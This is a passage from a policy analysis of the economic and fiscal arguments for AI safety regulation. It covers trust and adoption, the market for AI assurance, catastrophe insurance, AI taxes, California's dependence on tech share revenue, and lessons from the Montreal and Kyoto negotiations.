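Investment data are no more conclusive. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that venture investment in AI in EU countries has not risen above its 2021 level. The Commission proposed the Act that year, but 2021 was also a peak year for venture capital generally. Very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so a few investment decisions can outweigh any effect a law has on a national total.

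### Trust and the use of AI

Supporters of safety rules often say that people will use AI more if they trust it. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, cites polling in which 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and warns that low trust will slow its uptake. The warning is plausible, but the poll measured only trust, not its effect on use. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, found that 66% used AI regularly while only 46% were willing to trust it. Evidently many people use AI without trusting it, perhaps because it is convenient or their employer expects it.

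Even where trust and use are correlated, everyday use of AI may lead people to trust it, rather than trust leading them to use it. A better test would be to introduce a safety rule or certificate in some places first and see whether use rose faster there. For the rule to increase use overall, it would have to change what people believe about AI, and the extra use would have to exceed the use lost because the rule delayed products or made them more expensive.

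The GDPR is a partial test, since its supporters also hoped it would increase trust, though none of the figures here isolates that effect. The Oxford researchers note that app downloads rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, but Janßen and colleagues predict that the shortage of new apps would eventually reduce total use by 30.6%. They also found that the average new app had more users after the law. This could mean that people trusted apps more, but they attribute it to higher costs, which discouraged developers from launching apps with few expected users.

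Whether regulation increases trust also depends on why people distrust AI. A law against helping terrorists build weapons will not reassure someone who worries about wrong answers or losing a job. Polls find wide support for regulating AI, but people can support a rule without intending to use AI more once it passes. The argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust is more convincing for business customers. Kraprayoon notes that AI companies need good security to sell to large firms and regulated industries, and a hospital or bank may refuse to buy a system until someone independent has checked it.

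### The market for testing AI

In 2024 the British government estimated that 524 UK firms sold products or services for independently testing, auditing or certifying AI, an industry it calls AI assurance. It estimated that the industry contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy and could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. Advocates of regulation can present these figures as evidence that safety rules create growth and jobs.

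An auditor's income is a compliance cost to the developer. If a law makes a developer pay £10 million for an audit, and an analyst records that sum as both a cost to the developer and a benefit to the auditor, the two cancel out and the rule wrongly appears to be free. This leaves out the other useful work the engineers could have done instead of the audit. The correct calculation counts their time once, as a cost, and compares it with what the audit achieved.

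An audit may reveal a fault before it causes harm, or let a careful developer prove to customers that its product is safe. Those who buy testing voluntarily presumably think it is worth the price, so voluntary spending on audits is better evidence of their value than spending required by law. Foreign sales also benefit the seller's country. If a British firm tests an American model, Britain gains income and an American company bears the cost, though globally the fee is only a transfer.

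The size of the compliance industry is a poor measure of whether people are safer. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 75 applications on Hugging Face meant to help others comply with the AI Act, such as tools that check a model's documentation for missing information. If publishers respond by adding a sentence that claims compliance, the market for such tools can grow while the models stay the same.

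### Safety as a selling point

Arbel compares Ford, whose seat belts gave it no advantage over its rivals in 1956, with Volvo. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the design, and later became one of the best-known brands in the industry. Arbel concludes that Volvo understood something about customers that its competitors missed.

Both stories can be true because Volvo was a midsize company that could prosper by attracting the minority of buyers who cared most about safety, while Ford was competing with Chevrolet for nearly everyone else. Volvo's example spread slowly. US federal law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years later, and wearing three-point belts took decades to become the norm. A company with a reputation for safety can do well in a market where most products remain unsafe, but its success does not protect people from other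 companies' products.

Arbel also points to a US government programme that gives workplaces with good safety practices a flag to display. Participants have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but workplaces need a good safety record to join, so the difference is not the effect of the flag. Frontier developers have not always behaved as if safety were their best investment. According to Arbel, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its secured computing power to a safety team and later gave the team 1% to 2%.

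### What accidents cost an industry

A serious accident can hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors and restarted them only slowly. Germany closed eight reactors within months and the last three in 2023, although none of them had suffered a comparable accident. The owners lost far more than ordinary safety improvements would have cost. Nuclear companies had already recognised this shared danger. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the American industry set up its own organisation to raise safety standards at every plant, as Arbel describes.

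This supports the case for a rule that binds all developers, because no developer can protect itself from a competitor's carelessness. But the history does not show that accidents alone stopped the growth of nuclear power, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Governments also caused much of the later damage by tightening the rules or closing plants. Critics of regulation cite the same history as proof that excessive caution can ruin a useful technology. An early safety rule benefits an industry most if it prevents an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

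Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies similar reasoning to countries. He argues that AI competition is partly a sprint to build the most advanced systems and partly a marathon to accumulate benefits, net of the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages those risks well could overtake the one that won the sprint. For example, if one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $20 billion to accidents, while a more careful country gains $90 billion and loses $5 billion, the careful country is ahead by $5 billion a year, and its lead compounds if it reinvests the difference.

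If accident losses were instead $8 billion and $2 billion, the less careful country would be ahead. Jackson's four scenarios with different levels of loss are illustrative, and nobody yet has good data on what AI accidents cost a national economy. The argument works best for damage that stays within a country's borders. If one country's carelessness caused a pandemic, the careful country would suffer too and lose much of its advantage. Much of what Jackson recommends is resilience, the ability of firms, infrastructure operators and governments to keep working when AI systems fail. A country could build that without placing any new duty on model developers.

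## Evidence on public budgets: uninsured losses, taxes and dependence on the AI boom

A government may have to pay when an AI accident costs more than the responsible company can cover, but it also collects tax on the AI industry's profits, wages and share gains. Safety requirements could reduce both the state's losses and its revenue, so a finance ministry may have reasons to support them and reasons to oppose them.

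### Losses that companies cannot cover

A contingent liability costs the state money only if some event happens. It is explicit if a law or contract promises payment, and implicit if people merely expect the government to step in. For example, few laws before 2008 obliged governments to rescue large banks, but many governments did so in the financial crisis that year. The liability for an AI catastrophe is mostly implicit. It includes emergency services, medical care, aid to victims and lost tax revenue from damaged businesses.

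A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and a $50 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an average of $100 million a year. But the developer cannot lose more than its $1 billion, so its own average saving would be only $5 million a year, and it has no financial reason to take the precaution. If the accident happens, the other $19 billion falls on the victims and on any government that helps them.

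Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer responsible for the full $20 billion would need a premium of at least $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer would then spend $50 million to save $100 million. Insurance works this way only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise, it may make the developer less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents (moral hazard).

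*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse cover to those who ignore safety standards. Some have also paid for safety research, but others have underpriced premiums to win customers or encouraged customers to treat safety as a formality.

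### Nuclear and terrorism insurance

Two American laws divide very large losses between companies and taxpayers. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear power stations while they faced unlimited liability. It passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to exclude terrorism from their policies.

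| Part of the loss | Nuclear accident | Terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's own insurance pays up to $500 million | Each insurer pays up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance covered |
| Next | All reactor operators contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor | The federal government pays 80% and insurers pay 20% |
| Largest losses | Operators owe nothing above a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what else to pay | Neither insurers nor the government must pay for insured losses above $100 billion a year |

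The nuclear arrangement gives every operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The terrorism programme does less to encourage prevention, because the owner of an office building can do little to stop an attack and the government charges nothing in advance, although it can recover some of its spending later through a surcharge on policyholders. AI developers have more control over their own accidents, so the nuclear law is the closer precedent. But American nuclear operators rarely compete directly for customers, so they can share safety information more easily than rival AI companies could.

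Both laws leave the state with part of the risk. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the limit on nuclear liability was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, because it considered a very large accident extremely unlikely. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion, several times what American operators would have to pay. A contingent liability can therefore look almost free in a budget for decades. If Congress offered AI developers a similar limit in return for buying insurance, it would move the largest losses to taxpayers without making them less likely.

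### Whether AI developers could pay

Many ordinary business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they probably cover most small AI accidents by default. Insurers have begun to change this. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. Insurers also avoid risks they cannot price, so these steps do not show that they expect a catastrophe.

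Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap how much the insurer pays for a single error, no matter how many people sue.

Trout examines whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe themselves by considering the effect of a $20 billion bill, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. The bill could plausibly have bankrupted many smaller developers, including Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI's ability to pay was uncertain because it would have depended on whether investors were willing to provide more money.

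Trout expected developers' inability to pay to be the main reason for requiring insurance, and was surprised to conclude that other problems matter more. Developers are racing for customers, they cannot keep all the benefits of safety research that competitors can copy, and their founders may be overconfident. One company's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout's employer underwrites AI insurance and so has an interest in compulsory cover, but this finding weakens the usual argument for requiring it.

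The 2025 figures are out of date for Anthropic, which Trout thought a $20 billion bill might bankrupt. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). In November it raised another $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*. It could now pay $20 billion, though its suppliers also have large claims on its cash, and a serious accident would probably reduce its income just when it had to pay.

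The strength of the fiscal argument therefore depends on the size of the disaster. The largest developers could pay for $1 billion in property damage, the threshold in SB 53, without public help if courts held them responsible. A $1 trillion disaster would cost more than seven times Anthropic's September cash. Private insurance could not cover it either, because Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and that capital also has to back all their other policies. For losses on this scale, a government can protect its budget only by making the disaster less likely. The case for preventing human extinction has to rest on the value of the lives saved, because there would be no budget left to protect.

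Trout recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, through a specialised insurer that they would preferably own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear its own risk. Trout expects a broad requirement covering everyday accidents to achieve less, because customers who suffer such accidents already put pressure on developers.

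### Taxes on AI

Most proposals to tax AI aim to replace lost revenue, not to prevent accidents. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that automation could erode taxes on labour, the largest source of government revenue. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes could raise as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

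Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and α rises from 40% to 80%, the maximum falls from about 46% of GDP to 18%. These values are illustrative, and no government knows whether AI will shift income that far.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which developers would owe as a percentage of what they charge customers for tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces, and developers already bill by the token. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, and the revenue would go to the country where the customer used the model. This would help countries that host no developers. It would also make it harder to avoid tax by moving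 profits abroad, a practice that the global minimum tax was designed to limit.

The tax would raise a modest amount at first. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A 10% tax on all of it would raise at most $6.8 billion, roughly 0.1% of what the US federal government collects. The exemption for businesses would reduce this amount, and people who run a model on their own computers would not pay the tax because they buy no tokens.

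A token tax would also do little for safety, because well-tested and dangerous models would be taxed at the same rate. A tax on computing operations could be more relevant to safety if it covered training, since it would make the largest models more expensive to build. Irwin and colleagues see this as a drawback and rate the risk to innovation as high for a computing tax and low for a token tax. Someone who wants frontier development to slow down might prefer the computing tax for the same reason. A tax on AI chips, which Jones suggested as a way to fund safety research, would also raise the cost of training, but it would apply equally to harmless uses of the same chips.

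### Why revenue and safety can conflict

Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year, an outside safety audit costs $30 million per model, and the government charges a fee for each model released without one. If the fee is $20 million, paying it is cheaper than an audit, so developers commission no audits and the government collects $200 million. If the fee is $40 million, an audit is cheaper, so developers commission ten audits and the government collects nothing.

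An advocate therefore cannot promise that one charge will both fund public services for years and remove the danger it taxes. A finance ministry will usually prefer a charge that people keep paying, such as a low tax on ordinary use, while safety advocates should prefer one that developers can avoid by taking precautions.

Revenue can also give a government a reason to loosen a restriction. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. The government had restricted those exports on security grounds, but under the agreement it would earn more as the companies sold more.

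Irwin and colleagues argue that governments that live on oil income have less reason to serve their citizens. They fear that states could similarly neglect citizens if their revenue came from AI instead of people's work, and they want taxes in place before that happens. But a successful AI tax would make the state more reliant on AI income, so it might protect public services while making the government less willing to restrict the industry that pays for them.

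### Fees that pay for a regulator

A fee that funds a regulator needs to raise only enough to pay its staff. American drug approval is the best-known precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a new medicine, and the fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. In return, the agency agreed to target times for its decisions. Fees now cover around two thirds of the costs of its human drugs programme, and reviews have become much faster.

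The same approach could remove one budget objection to AI safety rules, that the state cannot afford enough experts. If a regulator cost $100 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.03% of a year's sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

However, Congress renews the drug fees every five years after the FDA negotiates with the industry, which gives companies some influence over their regulator. Deadlines may also lead to hasty decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator could reduce both problems if the law set its fees for a long period and let it extend a review when tests gave worrying results.

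### California's reliance on technology shares

Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares, which California taxes as income when employees receive them. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in 2025 that stock pay at large technology companies provided about 10% of all income tax withheld from pay, or roughly $10 billion a year. The Los Angeles Times article *California's growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026) reports that the proportion was just over 6% three years earlier. These figures overstate AI's direct contribution because the companies include Apple and PayPal, but they also exclude the tax that investors pay when they sell shares at a profit.

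In January 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom credited AI for a projected windfall of $42 billion over three years, according to Capitol Weekly's *Newsom betting big on AI*. By May his administration had raised its three-year revenue forecast by $16.5 billion, mostly because of taxes on stock gains. The Spokesman-Review's *AI boom helps erase California's multibillion-dollar budget deficit* reports that this eliminated projected deficits of $2.9 billion and $22 billion for the next two years. According to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026), the budget used some of the money to delay healthcare cuts. Patients' care therefore now depends partly on technology share prices.

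The windfall may not last. In November the Legislative Analyst's Office warned in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) that the stock market appeared to be in a speculative bubble. It forecast a $2 billion deficit for 2027–28 and much larger ones afterwards, exceeding $30 billion a year if the market crashed in 2027. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026), the state's reserves would not be nearly enough, and the state already has almost $30 billion of budget debt. California's finance department replied that revenue was still growing and that voters had just allowed the state to save more of it.

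This gives California a financial reason to avoid rules that would lower technology share prices. The state still adopted SB 53 in September 2025, when the boom was well under way. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so its passage does not show that California would accept a rule that could keep a profitable model off the market.

### Growth and share prices across the United States

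The federal government also taxes stock-based pay and capital gains, and it benefits when AI investment raises economic output. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report that AI investment added 1.3% to US GDP in the first half of 2025. Such figures can overstate the benefit to the US economy if they count spending on data centres without subtracting imported equipment. Unlike California, which must pass a balanced budget each year, the federal government can borrow during a downturn, so it has less need to protect this year's tax revenue.

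Share prices can also fall without any new safety rule. Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% and the S&P 500 lost 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Reuters attributed the pressure on technology shares to high valuations and heavy spending. A government that opposes safety rules to protect its revenue would still be exposed to such falls. To count lost revenue as a cost of regulation, it would have to show how much further a particular rule would lower share prices.

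### Commitments to buy computing power

Developers' long-term contracts make delay more expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November 10 filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due within 12 months, or almost $6 billion a month. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), which describes a filing made eight days earlier.

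Anthropic may owe much of this even if it does not use the computing power. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share may not apply to the later total, which Anthropic calculated differently. Anthropic would also need to grow rapidly to cover the contracts from revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

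An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that these commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend. It adds that millions of households will also oppose a pause once their pension and index funds own the shares. Reuters cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. But a broad index fund also owns hundreds of other companies that a catastrophe would damage, so its investors have less reason than Anthropic's founders to accept a small risk of disaster for faster growth.

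The effect of the contracts also depends on what a regulator stops. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has. If a rule paused the training of a new model, the company could therefore sell some of the freed capacity to them. An order to withdraw its main product would be far worse, because the company would lose revenue while its bills continued. The Common Dreams article proposes a federal licence with the power to pause training or deployment whatever a developer's contracts require, but someone would still have to pay for the unused equipment.

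### Which finance ministries would gain

Countries with few AI companies have the simplest fiscal interest in safety rules. They collect little revenue from the AI boom, but they would have to pay for hospitals and emergency aid if an AI-assisted epidemic reached them. They would gain most if the United States regulated its developers, since those developers might respond to a small country's own rules simply by selling elsewhere.

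Whether a safety rule would break even for California's budget depends on the rule. If a requirement lowered technology share prices by 1%, the state would lose about $100 million a year in tax revenue from stock pay. If a disaster would cost the state budget $20 billion, the requirement would have to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by half a percentage point to break even. A duty to publish a safety plan could probably break even with a much smaller reduction, because it would hardly affect share prices. A limit on release that lowered prices by 5% would need a reduction of 2.5 percentage points a year, which few people would consider plausible. The limit might still benefit society, since this calculation ignores lives saved and losses outside the state budget.

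The benefits of regulation are harder to see than a fall in tax receipts, which appears in the next forecast, because budgets don't record disasters that were prevented. Budget offices can still allow for uncertain losses, as California's analyst did by lowering its revenue forecast in case of a market crash. A finance ministry could similarly set aside money for AI disasters, though it would have far less history on which to base the estimate.

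If AI investment collapsed, a finance ministry would have less revenue to protect, but the government could become more eager to help the industry recover. Developers would also be less able to pay for accidents, just when the state had less money to spare. Developers could more easily meet a requirement to hold insurance or reserves while they still have plenty of cash.

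## Negotiations on ozone, climate and tobacco

Historians who want to know which argument persuaded a government first check the order of events. An argument cannot have caused a decision that officials had already made, so the date of a memo may be enough to rule out an explanation. An early date does not prove influence, because leaders ignore most of the memos they receive. Better evidence comes from documents that officials wrote for one another at the time, especially if they show that someone changed their mind after reading an analysis.

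Memoirs are less reliable because people tend to remember their own side's arguments as decisive. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, wrote that a cost-benefit study by the president's economists was a "major break" in the dispute within the US government. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) and the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a commentary on declassified papers, repeat this claim. Both take it from the same page of Benedick's book, so they are not independent evidence for it.

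A government may also adopt a policy for one reason and calculate its benefits later. Writers then use the story to support their own arguments. In 2012 Sunstein, a former Obama administration official, cited Reagan's cost-benefit thinking on ozone to argue for action on climate change, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012).

Studying only successful treaties creates another bias. Suppose ten negotiations began with equally favourable economic studies and two produced a treaty. A history of only those two would make the studies look decisive, even though equally favourable studies did not lead to a treaty in the other eight.

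### How the United States chose its position on ozone

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. American consumers soon halved their purchases of aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most CFC sprays. European governments resisted similar rules until well into the 1980s.

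A lawsuit gave the US government a reason to want a treaty. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and a court order required the agency to publish a proposed decision on further domestic rules by December 1987, according to cabinet committee papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The United States used only 27% of the world's CFCs, so acting alone would not protect the ozone layer, and it would put American companies at a disadvantage. The papers list avoiding this disadvantage as an important aim of the treaty.

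In November 1986, before the president's economists made their case, the State Department approved instructions for American negotiators to seek a freeze on emissions, followed by cuts of perhaps 95%, subject to scientific reviews. International discussions had produced few cost estimates by then. A paper for a workshop that September, published by the United Nations environment agency (UNEP, 1986), described the kinds of cost that controls might impose but did not estimate them.

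In early 1987 Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and other sceptics in the administration tried to reopen the question. On May 15 Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, set out the calculation that Benedick later praised (Moore, 1987, *Ozone Background Paper*). The Council calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. It put the cost at no more than $13 billion and the ratio of benefits to costs at about 100 to 1.

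That ratio implies benefits of around $1.3 trillion, or $1.3 million for each death prevented. The value per death is low because most of the deaths were decades away and the economists discounted them. Even if they had overstated the benefits by a factor of 50, the benefits would still have been twice the cost. The EPA could make this calculation because researchers had data linking ultraviolet light to skin cancer, but nobody has comparable data linking a safety test to the chance of an AI catastrophe.

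The calculation assumed that people would not protect themselves from the sun. According to Time, Hodel was ridiculed after the press reported that he preferred hats and sunglasses to new rules. The economists already had talking points in their files to answer this objection: people value being outdoors without heavy protection, so having to cover up would also make them worse off.

Documents from the time do not support Sunstein's claim that the cost-benefit analysis resolved the disagreement within the administration. The cabinet committee met five days after Moore's memo, and on June 9 Benedick told his superiors that the meeting had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions" (*Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1987). The committee was still split on June 18, when it sent Reagan a list of options (Domestic Policy Council, *Stratospheric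 Ozone*, 1987).

| Step | Positions on June 18 | American deaths prevented, in Moore's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Everyone in favour | 992,900, together with the 20% cut |
| 20% cut | Most agencies wanted it to happen automatically; Interior wanted a vote first; the science office wanted no schedule | Included above |
| Further 30% cut | Only the State Department and EPA wanted it to happen automatically; six agencies wanted a vote first; three wanted no schedule | 78,700 |

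The economic case was strongest for the steps that few agencies opposed. The further 30% cut, which divided the cabinet most, accounted for only about 7% of the deaths prevented. Moore thought this cut was probably justified too, but assumed another review would come first. His figures could not show whether the cut should require a vote to go ahead or take effect unless countries voted to stop it.

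Reagan wrote in his diary on June 18, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved the State Department's position on every disputed point, including the automatic 30% cut. The National Security Archive writes that the economists' analysis "must have" played a major role, but quotes no record of his reasons. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz. Reagan had also had a skin cancer removed in 1985, and on June 5 the Senate had taken up a resolution calling for deep cuts, according to govinfo's *Ozone*, an index of congressional debates. The resolution passed 80 to 2.

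The options paper gave Reagan one paragraph on costs and benefits. Another warned that without a strong treaty, Congress and the courts might force the United States to cut CFCs alone, which would harm American businesses. This second economic argument appealed to officials who doubted the science. The White House's *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987) adds that Congress, environmental groups and other countries were watching the negotiations closely.

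Scientific evidence was essential to all of this, but it had not settled the matter. The papers from May describe the cause of the hole over Antarctica as unknown and measurements of ozone worldwide as inconclusive. The economists based their estimates of deaths on scientists' models, so it makes little sense to ask whether science or economics persuaded Reagan. The Council of Economic Advisers at first doubted that regulation was wise but changed its mind after studying the data, which is good evidence that the analysis persuaded the people who did it. In the rest of the government, it probably helped to defend a policy that the State Department and EPA had already chosen.

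### What the EPA calculated afterwards

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The 50% target was a compromise between the 95% cut the United States had proposed and the freeze Europeans preferred.

Sunstein reports EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. By these estimates, the United States would have gained from acting alone, but other countries' participation more than doubled the benefit.

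His figures resemble those in the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The EPA valued the skin cancers prevented at between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, depending on how strict and widespread the controls were, and the benefits to crops at no more than $27.7 billion. The agency finished the analysis in August 1988, months after the Senate had approved the treaty, so the exact totals cannot have influenced Reagan, though his economists had taken their estimates of deaths from an earlier EPA study.

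The EPA's cost figure also excluded the higher prices that consumers would pay for scarce CFCs, because most of this money would go to other Americans. That is correct for a national total, but it doesn't show who paid. The Federal Trade Commission noted in 1988 that the EPA planned to give domestic producers all the permits to make CFCs. Those companies could keep much of the extra money consumers paid. Congress took back part of this windfall by taxing the chemicals from 1990.

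The main beneficiaries were people who avoided skin cancer. The National Security Archive cites a later EPA estimate of about 2.3 million deaths prevented among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, attacked the ozone theory in the 1970s and lobbied against strict controls. In 1986 it announced its support for an international limit on CFC emissions. Some historians think this change was strategic, because ordinary CFCs were not especially profitable and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to make. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

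The cabinet papers make that suspicion doubtful. DuPont estimated in public that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and take five or six years to reach the market. It might have exaggerated, but a company eager to sell a finished product would have had little reason to claim it was expensive and years away. The high price explains why DuPont needed a rule, since few customers would pay several times as much while CFCs were still on sale.

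Fear of unequal rules is a better-documented motive. DuPont warned that production could move to countries outside the treaty. American companies had already lost most of the aerosol market under the 1978 ban and faced further domestic rules, so they had more to gain from a treaty than European companies did. After the signing, the State Department reported wide agreement among federal agencies, Congress, industry and environmental groups that countries had to act together.

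Scientific evidence probably explains why DuPont then decided to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a NASA panel reported that ozone was already declining over populated areas, the company promised to end production. If DuPont had wanted deep cuts all along to sell substitutes, it is unlikely to have argued against them just before that promise. Its commercial strategy may still explain why it could afford the change.

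### Trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries

Even a treaty that benefits every member may fail if outsiders can make the banned product and sell it abroad. The Montreal Protocol therefore banned members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and provided for later restrictions on goods containing them. The options paper justified such measures as a way to keep countries from profiting by staying out and to keep American industry from suffering if the United States joined.

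A treaty's trade restrictions put more pressure on non-members as more countries join. Suppose a country saves $30 million a year by continuing to use CFCs and earns $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators. If treaty members buy a fifth of those exports, the country risks only $20 million by not joining, so it stays out. Once members buy four fifths, it risks $80 million and has good reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could make a similar threat only if they controlled something outsiders needed, such as advanced chips or access to a large market.

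Many developing countries expected smaller benefits from saving the ozone layer. The American cabinet papers note that darker skin gives some protection against the most common skin cancers, so these countries might care less about preventing them. Developing countries also used few CFCs but expected to need more. The treaty let them delay compliance by ten years, but this was not enough to persuade China or India to join.

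A side payment is money or another benefit that persuades a party to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. In 1990 members agreed in London to create a fund to help poorer countries replace CFCs, with $160 million over three years and up to $80 million more as large countries such as China and India joined. (Sunstein gives $400 million as the initial amount.) China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had stayed out for years even though the treaty already included the trade restrictions, so the timing suggests that the money mattered, although the restrictions were also tightening.

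Taxpayers in rich countries paid for the fund, which has since received more than $4 billion. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed new money for it until shortly before the London meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate policy. It did so even though a few hundred million dollars was tiny compared with the benefits the EPA had calculated. By 2008 the US budget office described support for the fund as an "on-going U.S. obligation", according to the White House's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection*.

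### Why similar reasoning led to refusal on climate

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States would have had to cut its emissions to 7% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, while developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Sunstein, whose Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, argues that American leaders judged both Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol on ozone by what their own country would gain and lose.

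| US benefits and costs, in billions of dollars | Montreal, with other countries | Montreal, United States alone | Kyoto, with other countries | Kyoto, United States alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The benefits of Kyoto were small because the treaty would hardly have slowed climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would lower the global temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C. Emissions from developing countries would keep rising, and the gases already in the atmosphere would continue to warm the planet.

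The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because the Montreal estimates count deaths far into the future and use a relatively low discount rate. A benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is worth about $138 million today at a discount rate of 2%, but less than $8 million at 5%, a difference of about 18 times. The contrast between the treaties remains after a rough adjustment of that size. Dividing the Montreal benefits by 18 would still leave them far above the cost, and multiplying the Kyoto benefits by 18 would give $216 billion, still below the $325 billion cost.

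Kyoto's cost is less certain than the table suggests. The $325 billion estimate applies if rich countries can trade emission permits with one another, so that an American company could pay for a cheaper reduction elsewhere. The cost would fall to $91 billion if all countries could trade, and rise to $852 billion if none could. Estimates for households varied even more. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration predicted that energy bills would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the annual cost per household at $2,700.

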